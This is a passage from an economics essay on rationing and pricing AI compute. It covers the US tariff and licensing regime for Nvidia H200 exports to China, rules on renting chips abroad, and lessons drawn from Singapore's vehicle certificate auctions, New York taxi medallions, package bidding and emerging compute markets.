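|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's price | $0 | $70 | $30 | $56 |
| Licence or tax | $70 | $0 | $40 | $14 |
| Government collects | $2,100 | $0 | $1,200 | $420 |
| Seller collects | $0 | $2,100 | $900 | $1,680 |

Buyers get 30 chips at a total of $70 each in every column. The reserve and the tax take money from the seller rather than the buyers, because the seller was already charging as much as buyers would pay.

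An auction may still bring in little when there are a few sellers instead of one. Krishna (1988), an earlier paper with the same main title, concludes that auctioning licences beats giving away tradable ones only if the quota is quite restrictive. Krishna's *Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas* suggests giving the seller part of the licence revenue. This can work when the seller has to charge the same price everywhere, so that a higher price reduces its sales in other markets. A seller that already receives half the licence revenue gains only 50 cents on each chip sold under the quota when it raises its price by a dollar, so it has less reason to accept lost sales elsewhere.

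Krishna wrote about a country that limits imports from a foreign company, so the lost revenue went abroad. With the H200, the government and the main seller, Nvidia, are both American. If Nvidia rather than the Treasury collects the scarcity value, its shareholders gain at taxpayers' expense. If Nvidia charges its Chinese customers less than the chips are worth to them, those customers gain the difference.

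### From a revenue share to a tariff

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell two weaker chips, the H20 and the MI308, to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Several former officials told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that this might be illegal, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge for considering a licence application. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, objected that putting a price on security concerns would signal to China and US allies that those concerns were negotiable.

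On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. This time the administration collected its share as a tariff on imports. The presidential proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), puts a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced chips. It exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups, research and most other domestic uses, so the duty falls mainly on chips imported for re-export. Companies can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out.

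A second measure gives sellers a reason to send chips made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls within the Commerce Department, previously presumed it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States, and only if an independent American laboratory first tests a sample of each shipment on American soil. Chips shipped straight from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial.

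The BIS rule itself contains no charge. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect the 25% without breaking the ban on licence fees. The tariff also changes who bears the risk that China will block a chip, because it is due when the chip enters the United States, before anyone knows whether China will let it in. A share of revenue would be due only after a sale.

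### What the charge came to

Chinese companies were ordering H200s at roughly $27,000 each, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. A 25% duty on that price would be $6,750. If the $27,000 already included the duty, the price before duty was $21,600 and the duty was $5,400.

The H200 performs about as much arithmetic as an H100 (its advantage is in memory), so $6,750 per chip is also about $6,750 per H100-equivalent. That is twice the top of the range Plan A seemed to imply for its accelerator permits. Spread over 3.9 years of continuous use, it is about 20 cents an hour, or 10% of the $2 rental price assumed earlier.

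Because the charge is a percentage of the chip's price, it would fall by a third if Nvidia cut its price by a third to compete with a Chinese chip, even though the H200 would be no less useful to China's armed forces. A fixed charge per unit of computing power would not change with the price.

### How officials rationed the chips

For each product, the BIS rule limits the total computing power a company can export to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to American customers since launch. If Nvidia had sold 1 million H200s in the United States, it could export 500,000. Sales of newer chips wouldn't raise the H200 limit, so it would almost stop growing once American customers moved on to the next generation.

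The exporter also has to certify that its Chinese sales won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, and won't use factory capacity that could have made similar or better chips for Americans. TSMC's customers wanted about three times what it could produce, so a strict reading would have largely confined Nvidia to selling chips it had already made. Tom's Hardware put that stock at about 700,000. The certificate might therefore have limited sales more than the 50% rule did.

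Neither condition determines which Chinese companies get the chips. In March 2026, officials were considering a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer, including AMD's equivalents, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November suggest that the final limit was looser. Tencent got permission to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips, and a subsidiary got permission to buy about as many from AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

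The committee's data cover December 2025 to May 2026. The requests below come from a Bloomberg report, Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The approvals for individual companies come from The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 |
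| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD (electric cars) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All Chinese buyers | 3.4 million | 879,868 |

Officials approved about a quarter of the total, but the requests are poor evidence of demand. PC Gamer, citing Bloomberg, reported in the spring that 75,000 chips was half of what Alibaba had told Nvidia it wanted, which implies about 150,000, less than a sixth of the number in the applications. Alibaba's plans may have grown, or several suppliers may have applied to serve the same order. But a company that expects officials to cut its request has a reason to inflate it, and asking for more chips costs almost nothing.

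### Approved but not delivered

Few of the approved chips reached their buyers quickly. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by February 24, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, about ten companies had clearance but none had received any chips. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

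Much of the delay came from Beijing. In January, Chinese customs stopped clearing H200s, and officials reportedly told companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government was restricting sales that Washington had licensed.

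Sales then picked up. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. Financial Express notes that Nvidia gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. The tariff on them would be at most $600 million, and less if some were Hopper chips that the tariff doesn't cover. If Nvidia and AMD had sold all 879,868 approved chips at that price, the government would have collected about $5.9 billion, less than 0.1% of its annual spending.

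About 600,000 H200s were meanwhile waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting cited by Financial Express. At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth $16.2 billion, several times what Nvidia had reported from licensed sales to China. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold, or the estimate may be too high. If they had all come through the United States under the new rule, someone had already paid roughly $4 billion in duty on chips that Chinese customers couldn't use.

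### Who got the premium

Krishna's monopolist raises its price until buyers want exactly as many chips as the quota allows, but Nvidia apparently charged less than that. At $27,000 each, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, about three times what Nvidia had in stock. Some of those orders were probably inflated, but resale prices also suggest that Nvidia could have charged more. Tom's Hardware reported that while Chinese customs was holding chips at the border, resellers valued servers with eight H200s at 50% above the official Chinese list price. A 50% markup on a single $27,000 chip would be $13,500, twice the American charge.

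Nvidia may have held its price down because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants Chinese companies to keep using its chips and software, and charging as much as they could bear would have encouraged them to switch to Huawei's. It may also have expected the shortage to be brief. Whatever the reason, a buyer who obtained an H200 at the official price kept a large part of its scarcity value, or could sell the chip to a reseller for cash.

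When the United States bans a chip, the US government collects none of the premium that Chinese buyers pay for it. Nvidia's B300 servers, which American companies can't legally sell to China, cost about $1 million there in April 2026, against a US list price of about $550,000, according to The Next Web (2026). Smugglers and traders share the difference, although part of it compensates them for the risk of arrest. Tom's Hardware reported that even servers built around the A100, a chip from 2020, roughly tripled in price as American officials cracked down on smuggling and Chinese customs held back legal chips.

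### What an auction would have changed

An auction would have given companies a reason to ask only for chips they wanted, since each extra licence would have cost money. It would also have let Alibaba, which got 8% of its request, outbid companies that valued the chips less.

That might have been bad. Grok 4's training run, at 246 million H100-hours, would take 75,000 H200s about four and a half months. It would take 950,000 of them 11 days, if one company could connect and power them all. A limit per buyer leaves some chips with companies that have less use for them, but makes it harder for any one company to assemble a very large cluster. Kang recommends a similar ceiling for a regulator that doesn't know which buyers do the most harm. The United States could have auctioned the licences and limited how many each buyer could win.

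An auction would have been a less reliable way to raise money from Chinese buyers than the tariff. If bidders had pushed the price of a licence to $13,500, Nvidia would have learned how much more it could charge for its chips, and it could have raised its price by that amount for the next auction, leaving buyers no reason to pay for a licence. A tariff raises money even if Nvidia charges as much as buyers are willing to pay.

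The government could instead have auctioned the export licences to the chipmakers. If Nvidia made a profit of $15,000 on each chip and AMD $8,000, and each bid up to that amount, Nvidia would win every licence at $8,000, more than the $6,750 tariff. But AMD would then lose the Chinese market altogether, and with only two large bidders, each might do better to settle for a share of the licences at a low price. The auction would therefore need a reserve price, and a reserve of $6,750 would have much the same effect as the existing tariff.

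An American auction could not have removed the uncertainty about whether Chinese customs would let the chips in. A buyer who values an H200 at $40,500 and can get one for $27,000 would pay up to $13,500 for a licence if the chip were certain to arrive. If the chip has a 50% chance of arriving and the buyer pays for it on arrival, the licence is worth half as much. But Nvidia reportedly wanted full payment in advance. On those terms, a buyer who can't get a refund or resell a blocked chip is paying $27,000 for something worth $20,250 on average, and won't bid for the licence.

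### Two governments, one shipment

The buyer's government may ration chips too. If the United States allows 30 chips and China admits only 10, Chinese buyers on the earlier demand curve will pay up to $90 for the tenth. But only 10 of the 30 American licences can be used, so an American licence is worth nothing even when sellers compete, and the Chinese import permission becomes the valuable one.

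Beijing can give that permission away or ask for something in return. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese regulators were considering how many domestic accelerators a company must buy with each H200. Such a requirement would work like a tax that goes to Chinese chipmakers. If a company gains $13,500 from an H200 but must also buy a domestic chip for $10,000 more than that chip is worth to it, the company keeps $3,500.

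Beijing's restrictions make H200 sales a poor test of the 25% American charge. Slow sales don't show that the charge was too high, because Chinese customs was holding chips that buyers had already ordered. High resale prices also don't show how much the American quota alone was worth. A better test would be sales to a country whose government let its companies import as many chips as Washington would license.

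### Whether to sell at all

Many critics thought the chips shouldn't be sold at any price. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress in January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to restrict chip exports to China (Roll Call, 2026).

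The administration replied that it was selling an older chip, under supervision, to civilian buyers. Exporters must confirm that the chips aren't for military use, and buyers must screen anyone who will use them remotely. Kessler said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Trump argued they would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

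The November data weakened the claim about civilian buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together got permission for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of helping China's military. But the list doesn't itself ban exports, and only Tencent was on it throughout. The Pentagon briefly added the other three in February and listed them again in June, after BIS had approved their licences.

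Trump's argument about demand depends on whether Chinese chipmakers could have supplied the same customers. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites a report that China was so short of advanced chips that the government was rationing the output of SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. If Huawei could already sell every chip SMIC made for it, imported H200s would mostly add to China's computing power and take few sales from Huawei. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because Chinese companies might invest less in new factories if they expected American competition. But a rule that made Chinese customers buy domestic chips with every H200 would undo much of that effect.

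Huang also argues that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replies that China will build its own chip industry in any case, and that American chips would give it a big boost in the meantime. Both positions appear in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Beijing's decision to hold back H200s supports Huang's reasoning, because it suggests that Beijing takes the risk of dependence seriously. But the decision also shows that Beijing can stop the sales before the dependence becomes serious.

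The 25% charge would compensate the public for harm of up to $6,750 per chip, but nobody based it on an estimate of harm, and the revenue doesn't make a Chinese weapon less dangerous. The charge also gives the government a reason to approve more sales. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials were already worried about trading security decisions for revenue when the administration agreed to H20 sales. The sums were small enough that revenue was probably not the main motive, though a larger scheme might tempt the government more.

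The issue was still open in December 2026. Huang, who had resigned in November and returned 11 days later, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, where senators from both parties questioned him about smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Smugglers pay no tariff and their chips don't count towards the 50% limit, so each smuggled chip weakens both measures.

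### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy enough accelerators can rent them in another country. The foreign data centre collects some of the scarcity value through the rent it charges. Until recently, BIS advised that its export rules didn't cover computing power provided as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing power, or about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

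A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold, so the rule affects far more than frontier training. It adds up capacity across linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by renting 700 chips at each of several connected sites. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to a restricted customer. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

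The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the shipments are reported. This gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones, which may have to wait for approval before expanding.

The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. If a court agreed that it did, Chinese companies could again rent access abroad to chips they couldn't buy, and a licence to buy H200s would be worth less to them.

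### The country quotas that never took effect

The November rule also formally withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 attempt to ration accelerators worldwide. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries remained largely shut out. Most other countries each got a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, although small orders and approved data centre operators could fall outside it.

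The quota was the same for large and small countries, and the rule set no price for a share of it. If a country's companies had wanted 80,000 chips, the quota would have left them 30,000 short. The scarcity value of the 50,000 they could buy would have gone to Nvidia if it raised its prices there, and otherwise to whichever buyers got licences first.

None of this happened, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), the Commerce Department later acknowledged that this suspension had let Chinese companies buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year. The quotas therefore left no evidence of what a place within them would have been worth.

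## Which pricing rules carry over from spectrum, carbon and vehicle quotas

The American charge on H200s was a flat percentage, and the Diffusion Rule's quotas had no price, so neither tested the pricing rules that governments use for radio spectrum, carbon and cars. These rules depend on features of those markets that AI may not share.

### What the rules depend on

A uniform-price auction works only if the unit is the same for every buyer and there are enough bidders that none can move the price much. A reserve price can be based on earlier sales only if the licence's value changes slowly. Permits can be traded freely only if the harm depends on how much people use rather than who they are, as with carbon. Any permit system also requires reliable measurement and buyers who can't avoid the price by going abroad.

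| | Spectrum | Carbon | Vehicle quotas | Training-run licences | Accelerator permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform unit | Within a band and region | Yes, a tonne | Within a category | Yes, if counted in FLOP | Roughly, in H100-equivalents |
| Stable value | Fairly, though licences are long | Fairly, if companies can save permits | Moderately | No | No |
| Many bidders | Often a handful | Dozens | Thousands | Five to ten | A few large, many small |
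| Harm proportional to use | Little harm at all | Yes | Loosely | No | No |
| Reliable measurement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with inspections | Of ownership, not purpose |
| Hard to move abroad | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

Permits for AI training are easier to standardise than computing power itself, because a regulator can issue every permit for 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever hardware the developer uses. Traders have struggled to standardise computing power, and an exchange that Deutsche Börse opened for it in 2014 closed two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *How to turn compute into a financial asset*. Even an hour on an H100 can be many different goods, depending on the chip version, provider, region and contract, as Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* (2026) explains.

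Pricing rules borrowed from other markets can't make the value of a compute permit stable. A mobile licence often lasts 15 or 20 years, while the benchmark chip for computing prices changes about every 18 months. In spring 2026 the rental price of an H100 rose 63% in a single month, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. A reserve price calculated from January's contracts could be badly wrong by June.

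Chip use is easier to measure where developers rent their chips. Christoph points out that cloud providers already record use by the chip-hour, because they bill for it. But Google and Meta train on their own chips, so there is no outside company's bill for a regulator to check.

The condition that AI meets least well is that the licensed activity cannot easily move abroad. A model trained in one country works just as well in another, whereas a radio licence for Ohio is useless in Ontario. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under half an hour. A government could instead require a permit for any large model that a company sells in its territory, wherever it was trained. The EU's AI Act already covers models on the European market regardless of where they were trained. A permit for sales would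 not stop a developer from training a dangerous model abroad and keeping it for its own use.

### Singapore's car certificates

Singapore has limited the number of vehicles on its roads since 1990. Anyone who registers a new vehicle needs a Certificate of Entitlement (COE), which lasts ten years.

The Land Transport Authority (LTA) sets the quota each quarter, based mainly on how many vehicles owners have deregistered. According to LTA's *Certificate of Entitlement (COEs) Quota for November 2025 to January 2026* (2025), the quota for those three months was 25% of the previous year's deregistrations, plus a small allowance for growth in goods vehicles and some adjustments, including an injection of extra certificates. Using a whole year's figures keeps one month of unusually high deregistrations from sharply increasing the supply at the next auction.

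Bidding runs twice a month, from noon on Monday to 4 pm on Wednesday. Each bidder pays a deposit and enters the most it is willing to pay, with a minimum of S$1, and can raise that figure until bidding closes (HeadTopics, *Category A COE premium hits record $139,001, first time above Category E*, 2026). All winners in a category pay the same price, S$1 more than the highest losing bid. The earlier auction of four training permits uses the same rule without the extra dollar.

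| Category | 4 November 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A: smaller cars | S$139,001 | S$130,100 |
| B: larger cars | S$132,334 | S$125,600 |
| C: goods vehicles and buses | S$92,000 | S$91,790 |
| D: motorcycles | S$10,689 | S$10,489 |
| E: anything except motorcycles | S$135,998 | S$136,000 |

In Singapore, the price of a certificate for smaller cars reached a record on November 4, up 36% from the first auction in January, according to ValueMax's *Latest COE Prices & Trends in Singapore* (2026). The auction drew 2,018 bids for 1,189 certificates, according to The Straits Times' *Cat A COE premium hits all-time high of $139,001*. Two weeks later the price fell 6.4%. Dealers told The Business Times that the record had frightened customers away (*Mainstream cars see biggest drop for 2026 as record premium kills sales*, 2026).

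On November 4, an open certificate cost S$3,003 less than a small-car certificate, even though it covers everything a small-car certificate does. Owners can also transfer open certificates, while *COE Bidding Results* (2026), the official dataset, notes that certificates in categories A, B and D are not transferable. Bidders had to choose a category before they knew the final prices, and some chose wrongly. An auction that accepted bids for "either kind, whichever is cheaper" would have closed the gap.

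Separate categories should stop buyers of luxury cars from outbidding everyone else, but the boundary between A and B has become less effective. In May 2022 the LTA redrew it to admit electric cars of up to 110 kilowatts to category A. Mass-market electric cars then became popular, and the LTA thinks they are a likely reason for the high prices in 2026. Carmakers have also sold lower-powered versions of some models in Singapore to qualify for category A. A FLOP threshold that separates large AI developers from small ones could become less effective in the same way, and faster.

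At S$130,100, a certificate costs close to a year's income for the median working household, excluding the car itself. It is also a flat fee, so it adds more than 400% to the pre-tax price of a S$30,000 car, while a category B certificate adds about 84% to that of a S$150,000 car. Both effects favour richer households, and those who can afford a certificate have less reason to use it for a cheap car.

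Singapore is considering merging its two car categories, with rebates for cheaper cars and surcharges for expensive ones. *Cat A COE price falls to $130,100* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes one option, in which buyers in the lowest price band would get S$15,000 back and those in the highest would pay S$15,000 extra. The rebate may save buyers much less than S$15,000. If most bidders near the winning price are buying cheap cars, each can afford to bid S$15,000 more, and the auction price could rise by nearly as much. The scheme would then mainly make luxury cars more expensive. Bidding credits for small AI developers would have the same weakness if most bidders near the winning price qualified for them.

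A minimum bid of S$1 works in Singapore because so many people want certificates. One round in April 2026 drew 5,614 bids for 3,150 certificates across all categories, according to LTA's *COE Bidding Results 2026* (2026). Even so, certificates for small cars sold for S$2 in November 2008, during the financial crisis. The cap still held, so the government lost only revenue. With five to ten bidders, an AI auction could produce a price that low without a crisis.

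### New York's taxi medallions

New York capped the number of taxis in 1937. Each taxi needs a medallion, a metal plate on the bonnet that gives the owner the right to pick up passengers who hail a cab in the street. The city had 11,787 medallions for about half a century, and about 13,600 by 2014. Medallions never expired, and owners could sell them, lease them to drivers or borrow against them.

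A New York taxi medallion cost about $200,000 in 2002 and more than $1 million in 2014, although drivers' incomes had barely changed. A New York Times investigation in 2019 traced much of the increase to reckless lending. Drivers, many of them immigrants, had borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars with little or no down payment, often through interest-only loans. The city advertised medallions as a good investment and made more than $855 million by selling new ones and taxing resales.

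Uber arrived in New York in 2011. Its passengers booked by phone instead of hailing a cab, so its cars didn't need medallions. When the city froze new licences for such cars in 2018, roughly 80,000 of them were working for ride-hailing apps, and the price of a medallion had fallen below $200,000. The cap on taxis was still in force, but it no longer limited the number of cars a passenger could hire. More than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy by 2019. In November 2021 the city agreed to guarantee restructured loans from the largest lender. The restructuring and a $30,000 grant would cut a typical owner's debt to $170,000, with payments of about $1,100 a month.

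An AI permit could lose its value just as suddenly if developers found a way to get the same results outside the rule, for instance by moving computation from training to when a model answers questions. Permit holders would anticipate this and lobby against it. Schwartz sees holders' support for enforcement as an advantage of permit markets, since cheating by others lowers the value of their permits. But for the same reason, holders may oppose a larger cap or a harmless new technology.

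The damage in New York was so great partly because taxi medallions were permanent. Suppose a permit earns its owner $60,000 a year and the interest rate is 6%. A permanent permit is worth $1 million, a ten-year permit about $442,000, and a one-year permit less than $60,000. If a new competitor then cuts the income to $12,000 a year, the owner of the permanent permit loses $800,000, while the owner of the one-year permit loses less than $48,000. A regulator should therefore sell short-term AI permits and be wary of banks that accept them as collateral.

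### When half the permits are useless

A developer that wins only some of the permits it needs may have wasted its money. It could train a smaller model, but customers may not want one that is clearly worse than rival models.

For example, a regulator sells ten permits of 10²⁵ FLOP each. Developer A needs all ten for a run worth $60 million and has no use for fewer. Another developer would pay $7 million for one permit, and nine others would pay $4 million each for one. Developer A's run is the best use of the permits, since the other ten developers together value them at $43 million.

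In a uniform-price auction, A can't profitably win the ten permits it needs for a run worth $60 million. If it bids $6 million for each permit, it gets only nine, and its own losing tenth bid sets the price, so it pays $54 million for permits it can't use. If it bids $8 million for each, it gets all ten but pays $7 million apiece, or $70 million in total. A sensible developer would therefore stay out, and the ten small developers would each get a permit and, without a reserve price, pay nothing.

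Package bids solve this by letting A offer $60 million for ten permits on condition that it gets all ten. The auctioneer looks for the combination of bids with the highest total, and A wins because $60 million is more than $43 million. A could then pay $43 million, the value the other developers lose because A wins. A would gain $17 million, and the regulator would have sold its permits to the developer that values them most.

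Package bids also settle a conflict between large and small developers over unit size. Small units suit a company with a modest training run, but a large developer bidding for them separately might win only some of the units it needs. A package bid lets the large developer ask for ten units or none, so the regulator can still sell small units.

If each winner pays only what its presence costs the other bidders, the regulator can end up giving permits away. Suppose there are two permits, A would pay $10 million for the pair, and B and C would each pay $10 million for one. B and C should win, but under this rule both would pay nothing, even though A had offered $10 million. Without B, the permits would be worth at most $10 million to the other bidders, and C already gets that much from its own permit when B takes part. The same reasoning applies to C. The economists Lawrence Ausubel and Paul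 Milgrom drew attention to this flaw, and several spectrum regulators have since used rules that raise the winners' payments until no group of losers has offered more. Under such a rule, B and C would pay $5 million each.

Small bidders can still lose to a large one even when they value the permits more in total. Suppose A values a pair of permits at $10 million, while B and C each value a single permit at $6 million. B and C can beat A only if their bids add up to more than $10 million. Each would like the other to bid most of that, and if both hold back, A wins.

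The number of possible packages is also a problem when an auction has many different items. Ten distinct licences can form 1,023 packages, and 30 can form more than a billion. Identical training permits avoid this problem because a bidder only needs to say how many it wants. The problem returns if the regulator sells permits for particular weeks or data centres.

### A private market for computing

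In July 2025 Auctionomics and OneChronos announced plans to build a market for computing capacity around package bids. Milgrom co-founded Auctionomics, and OneChronos already runs auctions for American shares. The plan was for companies to agree on prices for capacity in advance. Eventually they could bid for bundles of computing, electricity and energy storage, according to passages from the announcement that the blogger aritang quotes. In Salmon's account, a buyer might insist on an uninterrupted stretch of time or offer slightly less money for more hours on older chips.

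Buyers tend to think in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, while sellers think in clusters of chips and periods of time. Silvia Console Battilana, the other co-founder of Auctionomics, told Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* that much of the work had gone into defining what was for sale. Milgrom wouldn't explain in detail how they had defined it, and OneChronos wouldn't name any customers. In September 2025 the partners hinted that a launch was imminent, but they don't appear to have announced one by December 2026.

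Simpler markets have moved faster. In summer 2026 the start-up Computable invited sealed bids for time on H100s between August and January (*Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need*, 2026). Bidders specified a number of servers, a set of weeks and a price, making each bid a small package bid. Winners pay what they bid, which is easy to understand but rewards companies for guessing what others will offer.

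American exchanges also want to offer futures, contracts that let a company fix the price of computing in advance. CME Group planned to launch its futures on October 5, 2026, but postponed because it lacked regulatory approval (Newcomer, *Compute Crunch?*). Other exchanges were still seeking approval in mid-November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). An exchange in Bermuda already offers such contracts (Hindustan Times, *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*).

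In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission notes that companies negotiate most deals in private and that dominant companies may have a lot of power over prices. It reasonably asks what would stop a cloud provider from moving a price index by changing its advertised rates or sending its spare capacity to a different marketplace.

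These markets sell time on chips, not government permits, so they don't need a cap or an estimate of harm. But a regulator could sell permits through the same software. A developer could then bid for chips and permits together, so it would never have to pay for one without the other. Small developers would probably benefit most from a central exchange. Schwartz describes an American market in lead for petrol that officials designed partly to help small refineries, but these faced higher trading costs than large ones.

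### From runs to chips

Different pricing rules suit training permits and accelerator permits, because a training permit covers a single run, while an accelerator permit, like a Singapore vehicle certificate, covers a machine that will work for years.

A vehicle certificate in Singapore costs the same whether the owner drives every day or only on Sundays, so the government charges separately for driving on busy roads, at rates that vary by place and time. An accelerator permit would likewise cost the same for a chip that trains frontier models around the clock as for one that forecasts the weather. A government that wants to limit the total stock of computing power needs the permit, but a charge on use, like Singapore's road charge, would better address concerns about particular training runs.

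Singapore's vehicle quota formula would work very badly for chips. Singapore keeps the number of cars almost constant, so it needs few certificates beyond those that replace scrapped cars. But if purchases of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and chips last four years, the chips that companies retire this year provide only a thirty-ninth of the computing power they now want to buy, so a quota based on replacements would cut purchases by 97%. The regulator would have to choose a growth rate, as the AI Futures Project does in Plan A, and it couldn't work out a safe rate from scrapping figures.

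Singapore's renewal rule is more promising. A car owner can renew an expiring certificate for ten years by paying the average auction price of the past three months, or for five years by paying half that. A regulator could sell accelerator permits for one year and renew them in a similar way, which would avoid the medallion problem. However, the average lags behind the market. In November 2026 it was S$129,883 for a small car, about S$9,000 below that month's record. If the price of accelerator permits rose fivefold a year, a three-month average would be about 23% too low, so the regulator would need a shorter period.

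However, short permits would lead a company to buy fewer chips if it feared a large rise in the renewal price. After paying $34,000 for a chip, it would have to renew the permit at whatever price was set or switch the chip off. A limit on how much the renewal price can rise in a year would reassure the company, but the price would then respond less to scarcity.

Package bids matter less for chip licences than for training-run licences. A developer that wanted 32,500 H100s and got half of them could still finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months instead of three. That may be too slow for a company racing its competitors, but the chips keep most of their value and it can rent them out.

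### One price for several countries

If several countries shared a cap, an international body could sell all the permits in one auction. Suppose it sells five. Developers in a rich country would pay up to $100 million, $90 million, $80 million, $70 million and $50 million for one permit each, and developers in a poorer country would pay up to $60 million and $30 million. The rich country's developers get four permits and the poorer country's get one, all at the highest losing bid of $50 million.

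Developers in a poorer country may bid less for a licence even if their training runs would do as much good. Advanced chips cost much the same everywhere, but people with low incomes can't pay as much for the finished model. A model that gave medical advice to 100 million poor people might attract a lower bid than one that wrote advertisements for 10 million rich people.

Permits for AI training runs should cost the same in every country, although charging poorer countries less seems fair and has a precedent in climate policy. In 2021 staff at the International Monetary Fund proposed a minimum carbon price of $75 a tonne for advanced economies, $50 for richer emerging economies such as China and $25 for poorer ones such as India. Different prices are workable for carbon because most power stations serve customers nearby, but AI developers would register their runs wherever permits were cheapest.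 A reserve price based on harm should also be the same everywhere, because a model's danger does not depend on the wealth of the country it comes from.

A better approach is to keep one price and share the permits, or the money from them, more evenly. Suppose the poorer country is given two of the five permits. The developer there that values a permit most uses one, worth $60 million, and the country sells the other abroad for $50 million. The country gains $110 million, compared with $90 million if it had to use both permits at home. The buyer gains $20 million, because it pays $50 million for a permit worth $70 million to it.

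Unequal access to chips complicates this. On the earlier figures, a developer that pays $3 per chip-hour instead of $2 can bid about $70 million less for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A country that can't import advanced chips could use its permits only by training abroad, and would probably sell them every year. It would have an income but no AI industry of its own. Some governments would reasonably refuse that, and might ask for computing time instead of cash.

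Christoph suggests that groups of countries could accept one another's audits. A developer would then avoid paying for several reviews of the same run, but every country would depend on the most lenient auditor in the group. The countries would therefore need a common audit standard before they shared a price.

### Copying the procedure without the numbers

An AI regulator could copy many procedures from these markets. Regular auctions, package bids, deposits, a public register of permits and a single price for identical permits don't depend on what a permit is worth. But numbers such as India's percentages for spectrum reserves and California's 5% annual increase in its carbon price floor reflect the history of those markets, and nothing suggests that they would suit AI.

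The results of some procedures also depend on the number of bidders. In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of mobile spectrum in an auction where companies could see each other's bids, and each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. A 10% increase on 18.18 million is almost exactly 20 million, and Mannesmann's main rival, T-Mobile, took this as an offer to split the blocks at that price. T-Mobile bid 20 million on the cheaper five, and the auction ended.

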